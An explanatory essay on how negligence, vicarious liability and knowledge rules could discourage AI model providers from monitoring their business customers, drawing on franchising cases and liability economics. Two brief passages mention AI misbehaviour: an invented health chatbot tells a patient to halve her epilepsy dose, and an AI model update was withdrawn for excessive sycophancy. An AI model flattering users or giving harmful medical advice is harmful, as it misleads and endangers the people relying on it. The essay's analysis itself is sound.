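# Liability Rules That Discourage AI Model Providers from Monitoring Their Business Customers

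## Why might the law make it risky for an AI company to watch its customers?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (model providers) build general-purpose AI models and sell access to other businesses (deployers), which use the models to build products for end users. A deployer's software normally reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to the provider's computers and returns the model's output. Because this traffic passes through its computers, a provider can monitor how deployers use the model and cut off those who misuse it. But the law may discourage it from doing so, because courts often hold a firm liable for someone else's wrong on the grounds that the firm controlled the wrongdoer, knew about the wrong, or promised to check. A provider that supervises its deployers closely has more control over them, knows more about what they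 do, and promises more checking than one that doesn't.

Suppose that a company with six employees sells a health-advice chatbot that runs on a provider's model. In its standing instructions, the company tells the model to sound like an experienced doctor and not to send people to a clinic without good reason. A woman who takes epilepsy tablets tells the chatbot that they make her drowsy and asks whether she can halve the dose. The chatbot says she can, for a few weeks. Nine days later she has a seizure while driving, breaks her hip, and hits a cyclist who has never heard of the app. The cyclist's losses come to $3 million. The company has $150,000 in the bank and no insurance that covers the accident.

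The provider's terms require a qualified professional to review health advice before it reaches the public, but the deployer employs none. The provider states on its website that it monitors customers for violations. Three weeks before the crash, its automated filter flagged forty of the app's conversations as advice on prescription drugs, but nobody at the provider opened them.

Real deployers come close to this. In a thread called *API usage policy* on OpenAI's community forum, a developer described an app in which the model acts as "an expert longevity doctor". The app was becoming popular, and the developer wanted to make money from it but worried about an OpenAI rule against tailored health advice without professional review.

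### What each party can see and change

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and outputs, account and billing details, flags from its own filters | The model, the filters, the terms of use, the deployer's access |
| Deployer | Its own instructions, its users' chats and complaints | The instructions, the app's design and warnings, whether a clinician checks the answers |
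| End user | Her own conversation and her own symptoms | What she asks, and whether she follows the answer |
| Injured third party (the cyclist) | Nothing before the crash | Nothing |

A provider can see much of what its customers do with its service. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) lists the data a provider could use: the metadata of each transaction (its time, its size and the client's network address), the request, the response, anything the system generates in between, and profiles of normal use built from all of these. Providers already keep some of this data because they charge by usage. Usage patterns alone can suggest misuse. In face recognition, the paper's main example, a very high request rate or a large number of faces in one image may indicate mass surveillance. Request counts would be much less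 useful for the health chatbot, where the problem is what the messages say.

Providers can also keep the messages. According to OpenAI's API documentation, its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automated classifiers, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Some customers can get approval to have their content left out of these logs, so how much a provider sees depends partly on its agreement with the customer. Customers who get this approval become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

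Even full logs leave a lot out. In the invented case, the provider can read the exchange about the tablets but cannot tell from it whether a clinician checks the replies, or that the woman drives to work. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each party in such a chain typically sees and controls only the parts it manages. In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace mental-health chatbot. A company database adds recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the result as a crisis, another model writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's passing stress leads to a formal report.

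Knowledge and power are also divided between developers and deployers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses while deployers know the setting, and that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification to its model, while a business that modifies it may lack the information to judge the risks of doing so. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) considers a simple case in which the customer can only send queries through a limited API. Only the developer can then alter the model, and it can prohibit uses and even monitor them, so a regulator might put the main responsibility on the developer. But he adds that a general-purpose model has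 so many applications that its developer will find it harder to understand how customers use it.

(The EU's AI Act labels these parties differently. Under the definitions set out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the six-person company would be the provider of an AI system, and a "deployer" is whoever uses such a system under their own authority.)

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that users can easily switch off any external filters and that the developer generally cannot monitor use centrally. The developer also cannot recall the model. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outsiders found it excessively sycophantic, but it has no way to recall its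 downloadable gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. These developers do have some indirect signals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists a few, including abuse of comparable models sold through an API and publicly hosted copies of the downloaded model. If the health chatbot had run on a downloaded model, those signals would not have shown the developer its conversations. The developer would not have had the logs or the forty flags, and there would have been no account to suspend.

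### Four acts that go under the name of monitoring

People use "monitoring" loosely for at least four things a provider might do. It can collect data about a customer's use and have a person or program review that data for signs of trouble. It can also set rules for the customer and enforce them by warning the customer, restricting its access or closing its account. Strictly, only collecting and reviewing data are monitoring.

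The distinction matters because a provider can do some of these things without the others. In the invented case, the provider collected the conversations and set a rule about professional review. Its software did a first review, but no person did a second, and the provider took no enforcement action.

Providers combine the four in different ways. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, and a Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring to enforce the policy. The company's *Usage Policy Update* specifies that the high-risk requirements, which include human oversight and telling people that they are dealing with AI, apply when the model's outputs face consumers, not when businesses deal with each other. A provider can also review conversations without any employee reading them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system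 in which software looks for dangerous patterns across a customer's related conversations, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, which they can use to decide whether to take enforcement action.

In Europe, monitoring customers also carries a legal burden separate from liability for accidents. Javadi and colleagues note that a provider processing personal data to monitor its customers is probably a "controller" under the General Data Protection Regulation, with all the duties that follow. To process sensitive data, such as health data, the provider would probably need the explicit consent of the people concerned, but it could hardly identify them without first processing the data.

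### The kinds of liability

After the crash, the cyclist's lawyer has several ways to argue that someone should pay.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. The deployer looks negligent because it let a chatbot advise on epilepsy drugs with no clinician involved. The lawyer could also accuse the provider itself of negligence, for example for leaving the forty flags unopened.

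Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) reads the directive as treating AI providers as manufacturers. Under such a rule, the cyclist would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the crash.

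Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. The usual example is an employer who pays for an employee's careless driving on the job. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004), a case about an Arby's restaurant, called it "a form of liability without fault". If vicarious liability applied to the invented case, the provider would pay for the deployer's carelessness even if the provider had done nothing wrong. A claimant can plead both theories at once, and a provider that defeats one may still lose on the other.

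Some claims depend on what a firm knew. Actual knowledge is what its people in fact knew. If an employee had opened the flagged conversations and read them, the provider would have had actual knowledge that the app was giving advice on prescription drugs. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a firm as knowing because it should have found out, and a lawyer could cite the forty unopened flags to argue for it. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly argues that a developer cannot plead ignorance of risks that its system's own logs identified. Courts may also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) defines a wilfully blind firm as one that is aware of a high probability of some fact and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

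Finally, a defendant is judgment-proof if it is too poor or too thinly insured to pay what it owes. The deployer clearly is, because the cyclist could take everything it has and still recover only five per cent of the loss. The cyclist's lawyer will therefore look for another company in the supply chain that can pay, and the provider is the obvious candidate.

### Three things that can turn supervision into liability

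The lawyer now needs a reason to hold the provider liable for a chatbot that another company designed and sold. The lawyer could point to the provider's own conduct, namely its control, its knowledge or a promise to check.

A firm is generally vicariously liable for another's wrongs if it controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done, so a power it never used can still count against it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin reasoned that a firm that directs someone's work can make the work safer, and that the prospect of paying damages gives it a motive to do so. The worker, who usually has less money, has less to fear from a lawsuit. But the rule also means that a firm can reduce its risk of liability by keeping less control. *Franchisors and Vicarious Liability for Actions of Franchisees or Their Employees*, an article in the New York Law Journal, says that the less control franchise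 companies have or appear to have, the less likely a court is to hold them liable. In the invented case, the lawyer would point to the rule on professional review and to the provider's power to suspend the account.

Monitoring customers can be risky where the law protects a firm only until it learns of a wrong. Javadi and colleagues used the example of the E-Commerce Directive, which governed online hosts in the EU at the time. A host was not liable for a customer's illegal material so long as its role was passive and it had no actual knowledge of the illegality. Once it knew, it had to remove the material quickly. Javadi and colleagues were unsure whether an AI provider could count as a passive host. If it could, it might lose the protection by actively monitoring its customers, so providers might prefer to "play dumb".

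A provider that promises to monitor its customers can take on a legal duty it did not have before. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, a firm that volunteers for a protective task and does it carelessly may be liable to the people it was supposed to protect. American courts generally also require that the careless work increased the danger, took over a duty someone else owed, or led someone to rely on it. A plaintiff would naturally start with the provider's public statement that it monitors for violations. Negligent supervision is a related theory, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies to principals who fail to oversee agents acting for them. Unlike negligent undertaking, it depends on an existing relationship of oversight.

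These correspond only roughly to the four acts. Reviewing conversations gives the provider knowledge, and collecting them may be enough to establish constructive knowledge. Setting and enforcing rules looks like control. Telling the public about any of it may amount to a promise. The cyclist's lawyer would have much less to use against a provider that sold access, kept no logs and said nothing about safety, though that provider could still face a claim that the model itself was defective.

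### Why franchising is the nearest comparison

Employment is a poor analogy for this relationship because an employer pays workers and directs their work, while a provider neither pays nor directs a deployer. A web host is a closer analogy, but it stores what its customers upload, whereas the provider's model generated the advice about the tablets.

A franchisor owns a brand and business system and licenses them to an independent business, the franchisee, which pays for the licence and runs its own shop. In the Arby's case, the franchisee had to follow the franchisor's manual. The franchisor could inspect the premises, test the food, and end the licence if the franchisee did not correct a breach within ten days. Similarly, a model provider can set rules in a usage policy, check its logs and suspend an account.

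Franchisors also face this dilemma. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin observed that detailed standards and inspection rights are integral to protecting a trademark under the Lanham Act, the American trademark statute. Franchisors therefore have a strong legal reason to supervise their franchisees, but that supervision can serve as evidence of control when a customer is hurt. American courts have dealt with claims seeking to hold franchisors liable on this basis since at least 1967. The industry is large enough to produce many such claims, since by 2000 franchises accounted for about $1 trillion a year in American retail sales, over 40 per cent of the total. The Wisconsin court reasoned that franchisors would almost always be exposed to liability for their franchisees' wrongs if ordinary brand standards counted as control. It therefore joined the courts that look for control over the particular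 part of the business that caused the harm.

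## When is a franchisor liable for what its franchisee does?

The right-to-control test comes from the old law of master and servant. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin defines a servant as someone who performs a service for another who controls, or has the right to control, his "physical conduct" while he does it. An independent contractor works for someone else but decides how to do the job. If a shop's employee drops a ladder on a customer, the shop pays, but if a roofing firm the shop hired for the day drops it, usually only the roofing firm pays. Courts look past the label in the contract when they decide whether someone is a servant or an independent contractor.

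Franchising fits this test poorly because the franchisee hires its own staff and bears its own losses, but the franchisor may dictate the menu, uniforms, opening hours and wall colour by contract. As the Wisconsin court feared, counting all such standards as control would make nearly every franchisor a master. Some courts came close to that view in the 1970s and let claims go to trial based on general operating standards.

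Most courts have since moved to the instrumentality test, which makes a franchisor liable only if it controlled, or had the right to control, the daily running of whatever caused the harm. This "instrumentality" might be the locks on a shop, the driving of a delivery van or the supervision of staff.

Many of the cases are rulings on summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial when a judge decides that no reasonable jury could find for the claimant. If a franchisor is denied summary judgment, it has to face a jury but may still win.

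### Miller v. McDonald's: instructions on preparing food

Joni Miller bit into a heart-shaped sapphire in a Big Mac in Tigard, Oregon. 3K Restaurants owned the restaurant under a licence from McDonald's, so the trial judge dismissed her claim against McDonald's. The Court of Appeals of Oregon, in *Miller v. McDonald's Corp* (1997), sent the claim back for trial.

The court distinguished setting a standard from prescribing a method, using two older cases as examples. Shell had required an Alabama petrol station to do mechanical work in a workmanlike manner but let the dealer decide how, and Shell won. Hilton had given a Delaware hotel a detailed and partly compulsory manual on everything from cleaning rooms to buying food, and the claim against Hilton survived. McDonald's looked more like Hilton because 3K could use only the methods of handling and preparing food that McDonald's chose, and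 McDonald's enforced them by sending inspectors and keeping the power to cancel the licence.

Some witnesses testified that 3K had more freedom in practice than the written terms gave it. The court relied on the written terms because the test was the right to control. But it also tied that right to "the precise part" of the business in which the stone had allegedly got into the sandwich. The Wisconsin court later called *Miller* consistent with the narrower test for that reason, even though the result seemed to contradict the general trend.

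### Wu v. Dunkin' Donuts: advice about security

Wendy Hong Wu worked the night shift, usually alone, at a Dunkin' Donuts in Queens that had been robbed at least four times. In May 1995, two young men got behind the counter and raped her. She argued that the franchisor, Dunkin' Donuts, had taken charge of the store's security and handled it badly.

Dunkin' Donuts had hired a security consultant in 1994 and printed his articles in a newsletter for franchisees. Its training for managers covered security, and at one time it had circulated a list of equipment that included an alarm and a lockable safe. It also required the shop to stay open all night. The federal judge in *Wendy Hong Wu v. Dunkin' Donuts, Inc* (District Court, E.D. New York, 2000) accepted that the opening hours may have increased the need for security but found that they left the franchisee free to choose its own protection.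 The company's other guidance on security was only a recommendation, and the franchisee had put in its own partition, alarm and camera without asking for approval.

The judge then added that liability for such advice "could discourage franchisors such as DD" from making their franchisees more alert to security. Of the four leading opinions (*Miller*, *Wu*, *Kerl* and *Patterson*), only hers makes this policy argument. She offered it as a prediction, after she had already found that DD had too little control, and cited no franchisor that had stopped giving such advice.

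Her ruling protects advice better than it protects monitoring. Dunkin' Donuts avoided liability partly because it had monitored so little. Its inspectors checked quality, service and cleanliness. They noticed the new partition and alarm but did not assess whether these were needed or good enough, and franchisees did not have to report robberies. If the company had collected robbery reports and sent someone to test the locks, it would have had a better chance of preventing the attack but a weaker defense in the lawsuit.

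Ms Wu also relied on negligent undertaking, which the New York courts call assumed duty. She had to show that she relied on the company's security programme and that it left her more vulnerable than if the company had done nothing. She had no evidence that she had ever heard of the newsletter, so this argument failed too. But the judge acknowledged two Illinois cases, against McDonald's and Domino's, in which the franchisors had assumed a duty. Like Dunkin' Donuts, those franchisors had suggested security measures, but they had also reviewed their franchisees' security, and one had required time-delay safes.

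In *Wendy Hong Wu v. Dunkin' Donuts, Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the decision. It did not settle whether liability under New York law depends on the franchisor's right to control the franchisee or on its exercise of that right, since Ms Wu would lose either way. The distinction matters to a franchisor deciding how closely to monitor its franchisees. To avoid liability, it can keep broad powers and leave them unused if only exercise counts, but it has to give them up if the right itself counts.

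Other courts have followed *Wu*. In *VanDeMark v. McDonald's Corp* (2006), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire ruled for the franchisor on similar grounds. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the court contrasted McDonald's manuals, which recommended security procedures, with the Illinois McDonald's case, in which the company's executives had managed security directly. Franchisors can't rely on this distinction between advice and control everywhere, though. In 1991 a Florida court held that Holiday Inn could be liable for a brawl in a franchisee's car park. The court relied on a standards manual, compulsory safety training for managers, a loss-prevention manual and a right to re-enter the premises. The judge in *Wu* observed that Holiday Inn was no more involved than other franchisors had been in cases they won.

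### Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen: the narrower test

In June 1999 Harvey Pierce, a jail inmate on work release, walked out of his job at an Arby's in Madison, Wisconsin. He crossed the street to a Wal-Mart car park and shot his former girlfriend, Robin Kerl, and her fiancé, David Jones. Jones died, and Kerl was permanently disabled. She and Jones's estate argued that the franchisee had supervised Pierce carelessly and that Arby's, as the franchisor, was liable.

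The Wisconsin court found standards in the contract. It also found a clause on the subject of the lawsuit, requiring the franchisee to "hire, train, maintain and properly supervise" its staff, and a manual with guidelines for doing so. But the clause was general, and Arby's had no power to step in and manage the employees. The court treated Arby's right to end the licence as different in kind from a right to run the restaurant. In Oregon, a similar power to end the agreement had helped to establish control.

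The court adopted the instrumentality test, so Arby's could be vicariously liable only if it controlled, or had the right to control, how the franchisee supervised its staff from day to day. The court cited ten earlier decisions in favor of franchisors, on matters as different as icy pavements, pesticides in a hotel and a murder by a fellow employee.

On incentives, it reasoned that vicarious liability does less to improve safety when the franchisor is far away and nobody from head office supervises the work each day. That is a reason to think liability would do little good, whereas the New York judge in *Wu* thought it might do harm.

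### Patterson v. Domino's: "get rid of this guy"

Taylor Patterson, who served customers at a Domino's in Southern California, alleged that an assistant manager repeatedly groped her at work. Her father called Domino's. Claudia Lee, a Domino's "area leader" who monitored 101 stores, then told the store's owner, Daniel Poff, that he had to "get rid of this guy".

In 2014 the Supreme Court of California ruled four to three for Domino's in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza*. The majority held that a franchisor is liable for such harassment only if it has "retained or assumed a general right of control" over matters like hiring, discipline and daily behaviour at work. This is close to the instrumentality test, though the court did not adopt it by name. Poff hired his own staff and had written his own sexual harassment policy, and he suspended the man and investigated. Lee had not threatened Poff,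 and the majority read her remark as advice.

The majority also counted in Domino's favour that it had no procedure for monitoring or reporting harassment complaints among franchisees' employees. Patterson's father had used a telephone line meant for complaints about food and service. However, the court said that a franchisor with general control over daily operations cannot escape liability just because it "failed or declined" to adopt a harassment policy. In other cases, the absence of a complaints system helps to show that the franchisor lacked such control.

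Justice Werdegar, writing for the three dissenters, mostly accepted the majority's statement of the law but thought a jury should hear the facts. She considered Lee's remark alongside an earlier episode, in which Lee warned Poff that another manager, Dave Knight, was "hurting your franchise" and Poff fired Knight within weeks. The majority answered that Knight had been using Domino's bags to deliver other food outside the store's territory, so Lee was only protecting the brand. But Poff testified that a franchisee who ignored the area leader's suggestions was "out of business very quickly". Werdegar argued that if Domino's could make Poff fire people, it controlled them whatever the contract said, and that relying on the contract would let franchisors opt out of an employer's duties.

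She has a point about the power to terminate. Formally, it only lets a franchisor end the relationship, but an owner whose savings are in the shop may find it hard to tell a hint from an order when it comes from someone who can start termination. The majority's best evidence is that Poff suspended and investigated the man instead of firing him immediately. But the man then stopped coming to work, so nobody found out what Domino's would have done if Poff had kept him.

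### Coryell v. Morris: a court that kept the broader test

In July 2016 a driver delivering pizzas for a Domino's franchisee in Pennsylvania turned left into Clarence Coryell's motorcycle and badly injured his leg. A jury found Domino's vicariously liable and set the damages at $2.1 million. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania upheld the verdict 8–1 in *Coryell v. Morris* (2025), after a smaller panel of the same court had ruled for Domino's.

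The court looked at the relationship as a whole. Domino's had issued fifty pages of operating standards, which it could change without the franchisee's consent. The standards covered the length of employees' fingernails, the number of telephones in the store and how to apologise to an angry customer. Domino's could inspect without notice and could end the franchise over violations. The court also considered several rules that were plainly safety measures, such as a limit on the cash that drivers carried and a ban on delivery vehicles with excessive wear.

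The Pennsylvania court did not require proof that Domino's controlled the driving, because the instrumentality test is not the law in Pennsylvania. The choice of test can decide a case. The court described *Viado v. Domino's Pizza, LLC*, a 2009 decision of the Court of Appeals of Oregon, as one in which a jury could have found that Domino's controlled its franchisee enough to make the franchisee its agent, but the claim still failed because Oregon law requires control over the specific activity that caused the harm.

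The law firm Duane Morris warned in *Pennsylvania Court Finds Franchisor Vicariously Liable for Acts of Franchisee Employees* (2025) that many franchise systems contain similar provisions. Domino's asked the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania to hear the case, and the International Franchise Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the request in a *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae*.

| Case | Manuals and standards | Inspections | Power to terminate | Advice |
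|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Miller* (1997) | Control, where they fixed methods of preparing food | Evidence of control | Evidence of control | Not in dispute |
| *Wu* (2000) | Brand protection | Not control; did not cover security | Not control | Not control |
| *Kerl* (2004) | Brand protection | Not control | Not control | Not decisive; general guidelines on staff |
| *Patterson* (2014), majority | Brand protection | Not control over staff | No threat to use it over the harassment | Not control |
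| *Patterson*, dissent | Less important than actual practice | Part of the pressure on the owner | Could force the owner to fire staff | A jury could see an order |
| *Coryell* (2025) | Control, taken as a whole | Evidence of control | Evidence of control | Not in dispute |

### What the customer believed

A franchisor that has no control over a franchisee may still be liable because it appears to have control. Under the doctrine of apparent agency, a firm that represents another business as its agent, and so leads someone to rely on that business's care or skill, is liable for the business's carelessness as if the business really were its agent. The claimant must prove that the firm made the representation and that she justifiably relied on it.

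Miller won the right to a trial on this theory as well. She had gone to the Tigard restaurant because she trusted McDonald's, and she saw only the McDonald's name, uniforms and menu. 3K's owners said that a sign near the counter identified them. The Oregon court left it to a jury to decide whether one sign could undo the impression created by everything else in the building. McDonald's argued that she had to show she believed the corporation ran the restaurants she had visited before. The court called this "at best, disingenuous", because the company had worked to make its own restaurants and its franchisees' indistinguishable.

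It drew on an earlier case about a man who bought a used van from a Texaco station. The station had worked on the brakes before the sale, and they failed soon afterward. Texaco's slogan was "Trust your car to the man who wears the star", and a federal appeals court let a jury decide whether the man had reasonably relied on it.

Not everyone can use the doctrine. In Michigan, a woman who slipped on ice outside a Howard Johnson restaurant lost because she had no evidence that she had relied on the chain. The Court of Appeals of Washington, in *D.L.S. v. Maybin* (2005), rejected an apparent-agency claim on behalf of a 15-year-old employee of a McDonald's franchisee. A cyclist hit by a delivery van would presumably lose too, because he never chose to deal with the brand. Courts also disagree about how much a company's advertising should count, according to a decision from the Vermont Judiciary.

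Unlike the control tests, apparent agency depends on what customers believe about who runs the business. A franchisor therefore can't reduce this risk by ending kitchen inspections. It has to change what customers see, for example by putting the franchisee's name prominently on the door.

### Why a franchisor can't simply stop supervising

Trademark law, however, requires franchisors to exercise some control. Buyers expect goods sold under a trademark to be of consistent quality, so an owner that licenses its mark has to police the quality of what licensees sell. If it exercises too little control, a court may treat the mark as abandoned, and the name is the main thing a franchisor has to sell. The California court cited this duty in a footnote. The Wisconsin court gave it as a reason not to treat ordinary inspection rights as control, and noted that federal trademark law was never meant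 "to create a federal law of agency".

That works well when quality control is mostly unrelated to the harm. Arby's, for example, could test its roast beef without supervising Harvey Pierce. It works much less well when bad food makes someone ill, because the franchisor's duty to protect its trademark then covers the activity that caused the illness.

The courts haven't settled what happens in that case. A Georgia court ruled for the sandwich chain Schlotzsky's after a customer caught hepatitis A from tainted food, although the chain had set mandatory standards for food preparation. *Miller* supports holding the franchisor liable. When the Arby's case was before Wisconsin's lower appeals court, Judge Lundsten raised the hypothetical of food poisoning. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Franchisors Case Analysis* (2003) complained that the majority had sent "markedly mixed signals" about it. The majority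 seemed to approve of *Miller*, which implied that a food franchisor would be liable for defects in its product, but Arby's only remedy for poor quality was to end the agreement if the franchisee failed to fix the problem.

### What a franchisor can safely watch

Where courts apply the narrower test, a franchisor can generally inspect signs, uniforms and cleanliness, and close down a franchisee that fails to meet brand standards, without becoming liable for everything that goes wrong in the shop. It can usually offer safety advice too, if the franchisee is free to ignore it. The risk of liability grows when the franchisor makes the advice compulsory and checks that franchisees follow it, because it is then supervising the activity that may hurt someone.

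The same supervision can also support a claim that the franchisor itself was careless. The Wisconsin court noted that judges in direct negligence cases also look at a franchisor's actual or retained control to decide whether it owed the injured person a duty.

A 1981 New York case, described by the judge in *Wu*, shows that simply observing a franchisee's conduct can contribute to a franchisor's liability. An underage, unlicensed employee of an Avis franchisee drove a car off the premises and caused an accident. Avis's representatives had often seen underage employees driving company vehicles around the site. An appeals court upheld the jury's verdict against both Avis and the franchisee, citing what the representatives had seen. The claimant would not have had that evidence if Avis had never sent anyone to look.

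## Why would a rule meant to prevent harm reduce supervision?

Counting supervision against a firm like Avis is odd, because economists usually argue for making one firm pay for another's wrongs so that the first will supervise the second more closely. That argument works if the firm pays whether or not it supervises, but it can fail if supervising is what makes the firm liable.

### The case for making the supervisor pay

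*The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) compares personal liability, under which only the wrongdoer pays, with vicarious liability, under which the victim can also collect from the principal. The principal is the party that employs or contracts with the wrongdoer, who is called the agent. Sykes counts franchisors as principals and franchisees as their agents.

The choice of rule matters little if the agent can pay any judgment and the principal and agent can cheaply agree on who will bear it. If the law made a franchisor liable, it would have its franchisee promise to reimburse it, and the franchisee would bear the loss just as it would under personal liability. But such agreements cost money to negotiate and enforce, and Sykes cited evidence that principals very rarely pursue their agents for reimbursement.

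The rule matters much more when the agent can't pay. The company behind the health chatbot had $150,000 and caused $3 million of harm to the cyclist. If the chance of such an accident is one in a thousand each year, the expected harm is $3,000 a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $150. Suppose spot checks by a clinician would halve the risk and cost $500 a year. They would prevent $1,500 of expected harm but save the company only $75, so it wouldn't buy them. Without the checks, people like the cyclist bear the other $2,850 of expected harm each year. Sykes treats this sum as extra profit for the principal and agent together, and that profit leads them to sell too much of a risky product too cheaply.

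Vicarious liability moves the $2,850 onto the principal. How much this improves safety depends on what the principal can observe. If it can cheaply see which precautions the agent takes, it can order the right ones and end the contract if the agent disobeys. Even an agent with no money will respond to that threat, because the principal is almost sure to notice disobedience. If the principal learns only whether an accident happened, it must rely on rewards and penalties afterward, and a further penalty has no effect on an agent that the accident has already bankrupted.

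Sykes accepts that vicarious liability could even make agents less careful in this second situation, because a principal that expects to pay for accidents may pay its agents less, which leaves them with less to lose. He thinks the effect is probably minimal, and that liability would still do some good by shrinking businesses that had grown too large because they didn't pay for their accidents. Many real relationships fall between the two situations, with a principal that can make spot checks but can't watch all the time. A model provider is in that position too, because it sees only part of what a deployer does.

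Sykes classifies principals by how much observation would be worth its cost under vicarious liability, and whether a principal actually observes its agent "is not determinative". The most important assumption in his analysis here, then, is that a principal owes the same for a given accident whether or not it was watching, so watching can only reduce its total liability.

Courts, by contrast, consider how much control the principal has over the agent. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), a survey of the economic literature, finds the traditional legal doctrine consistent with the theory, because it ties liability to how cheaply the principal can monitor or control its agents. But a firm can often choose how much control to have.

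### Giving up control to avoid liability

*Beyond Master-Servant* (Arlen and MacLeod, 2005) criticises vicarious liability for discouraging direct control. An organisation is generally liable for its employees but not for its independent contractors, so it can escape liability by giving up direct control over the people who work for it, even where such control is the efficient way to make them careful.

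For example, a delivery company that uses self-employed drivers could spend $200 a van on speed monitors and drop the drivers who speed, preventing $1,000 of expected accident costs per van. But installing the monitors would also make a court more likely to conclude that the company controls the driving, which would make it liable for the accidents that the monitors failed to prevent. If those accidents cost $3,000 a van, the company would pay $3,200 a van with the monitors and nothing without them.

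Arlen and MacLeod's second criticism is that vicarious liability encourages organisations to hire judgment-proof contractors. A well-funded contractor that faces a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million accident has to add about $10,000 to its price to cover the risk. A contractor with only $50,000 to lose needs to add just $500. An organisation that isn't liable for either contractor's accidents will prefer the cheaper one, other things being equal, and the cheaper one has much less reason to be careful.

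Sykes had noted the same temptation under personal liability, and vicarious liability was supposed to remove it. Arlen and MacLeod argue that it does so only for employees. If anything, it gives an organisation an extra reason to send risky work to outsiders.

The same logic could apply here even though deployers pay the provider instead of being hired by it, because a deployer that sets no money aside for accidents can charge its customers less, attract more of them and buy more of the provider's service.

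The instrumentality test weakens the first criticism for franchisors but does not fully answer it, because the supervision that still creates liability under the test is the kind most likely to prevent the harm.

### Records that prove someone careless

A firm may also avoid monitoring because of the evidence monitoring produces. Under ordinary vicarious liability, the principal pays only if the agent was at fault. If a delivery driver has an accident despite driving carefully, neither the driver nor the employer owes anything. The employer often has the best evidence of whether the driver was careful, such as tracking data or a supervisor's reports.

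As Kraakman describes it, Chu and Qian (1995) argue in *Vicarious liability under a negligence rule* that the principal in this situation has a powerful incentive to withhold what its monitoring has found, because proof of the agent's negligence also makes the principal liable. In the chatbot case, the forty flagged conversations would help show that the deployer was careless. If the provider's liability depended on the deployer's carelessness, handing over the conversations would also help the cyclist's lawyer win against the provider.

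Strictly, this is a reason to hide evidence. It becomes a reason to stop monitoring because hiding evidence from a court is dangerous, and a firm that expects to have to hand over its records can avoid the problem by never making them.

Another proposal would make the principal pay for the harm whether or not its agent was negligent, which would give the principal less reason to hide the agent's carelessness. Chu and Qian thought some of the problem would remain as long as monitoring made the principal more likely to be liable. For example, logs might show which of several apps had given the bad advice.

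### When it pays not to know

Unlike the firm discussed so far, a firm often doesn't know even roughly how dangerous its activity is, and has to decide whether to find out. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, examined how liability rules affect that decision. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise his results: strict liability leads firms to acquire the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care, but whether negligence does so depends on the details of the rule.

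For example, suppose a provider thinks it equally likely that an accident caused by a new app would cost $1 million or $100,000. Extra filtering costs $6,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. This prevents $10,000 of expected harm if the app is the more dangerous kind but only $1,000 if it is the milder kind, so the filter is worth buying only for the more dangerous kind. Without knowing which kind it has, the provider will go by the average benefit of $5,500 and decide against the filter. Finding out would be worth $2,000 on average, because half the time it would lead the provider to spend $6,000 and prevent $10,000 of expected harm.

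Under strict liability, the provider pays for all the accidents, so it keeps that $2,000 gain. It will investigate if doing so costs less than $2,000, which is also what society should want.

Now suppose the provider is liable only for negligence, and the court judges negligence by what the provider knew. A provider that never investigated owes nothing, because it acted reasonably given the average figures. If it does investigate, it must buy the filter half the time to avoid being negligent, at an average cost of $3,000. The provider is therefore better off not investigating, even if the information is free.

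The incentive reverses if the court asks what the provider would have known after a reasonable investigation. A provider that didn't investigate is then liable for accidents at the dangerous apps it failed to filter, which cost it $10,000 on average, while investigating and buying the filter when necessary costs $3,000 plus the price of the investigation. Shavell similarly finds that negligence rules lead to the right amount of both information and care when they require people to acquire the right information, or judge them as though they had.

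Negligence rules can also lead firms to investigate too much. Kaplow and Shavell argued in a separate 1992 analysis, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle discuss, that a firm may overinvest in information because meeting the standard of care frees it from all liability.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance, which Shavell left out. A firm that investigates may learn that its risk is high and face higher costs from then on. If it buys insurance before it knows, it can cover itself against both an accident and the possibility that its risk is high, at a price based on average risk. They find that a firm can therefore be better off not knowing, even under strict liability. Their model is quite idealised, with free information, competitive insurers and courts that never make mistakes. They also acknowledge that insurers commonly renew liability policies every year and may charge more after a bad record,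 so insurance doesn't completely remove the incentive to be careful.

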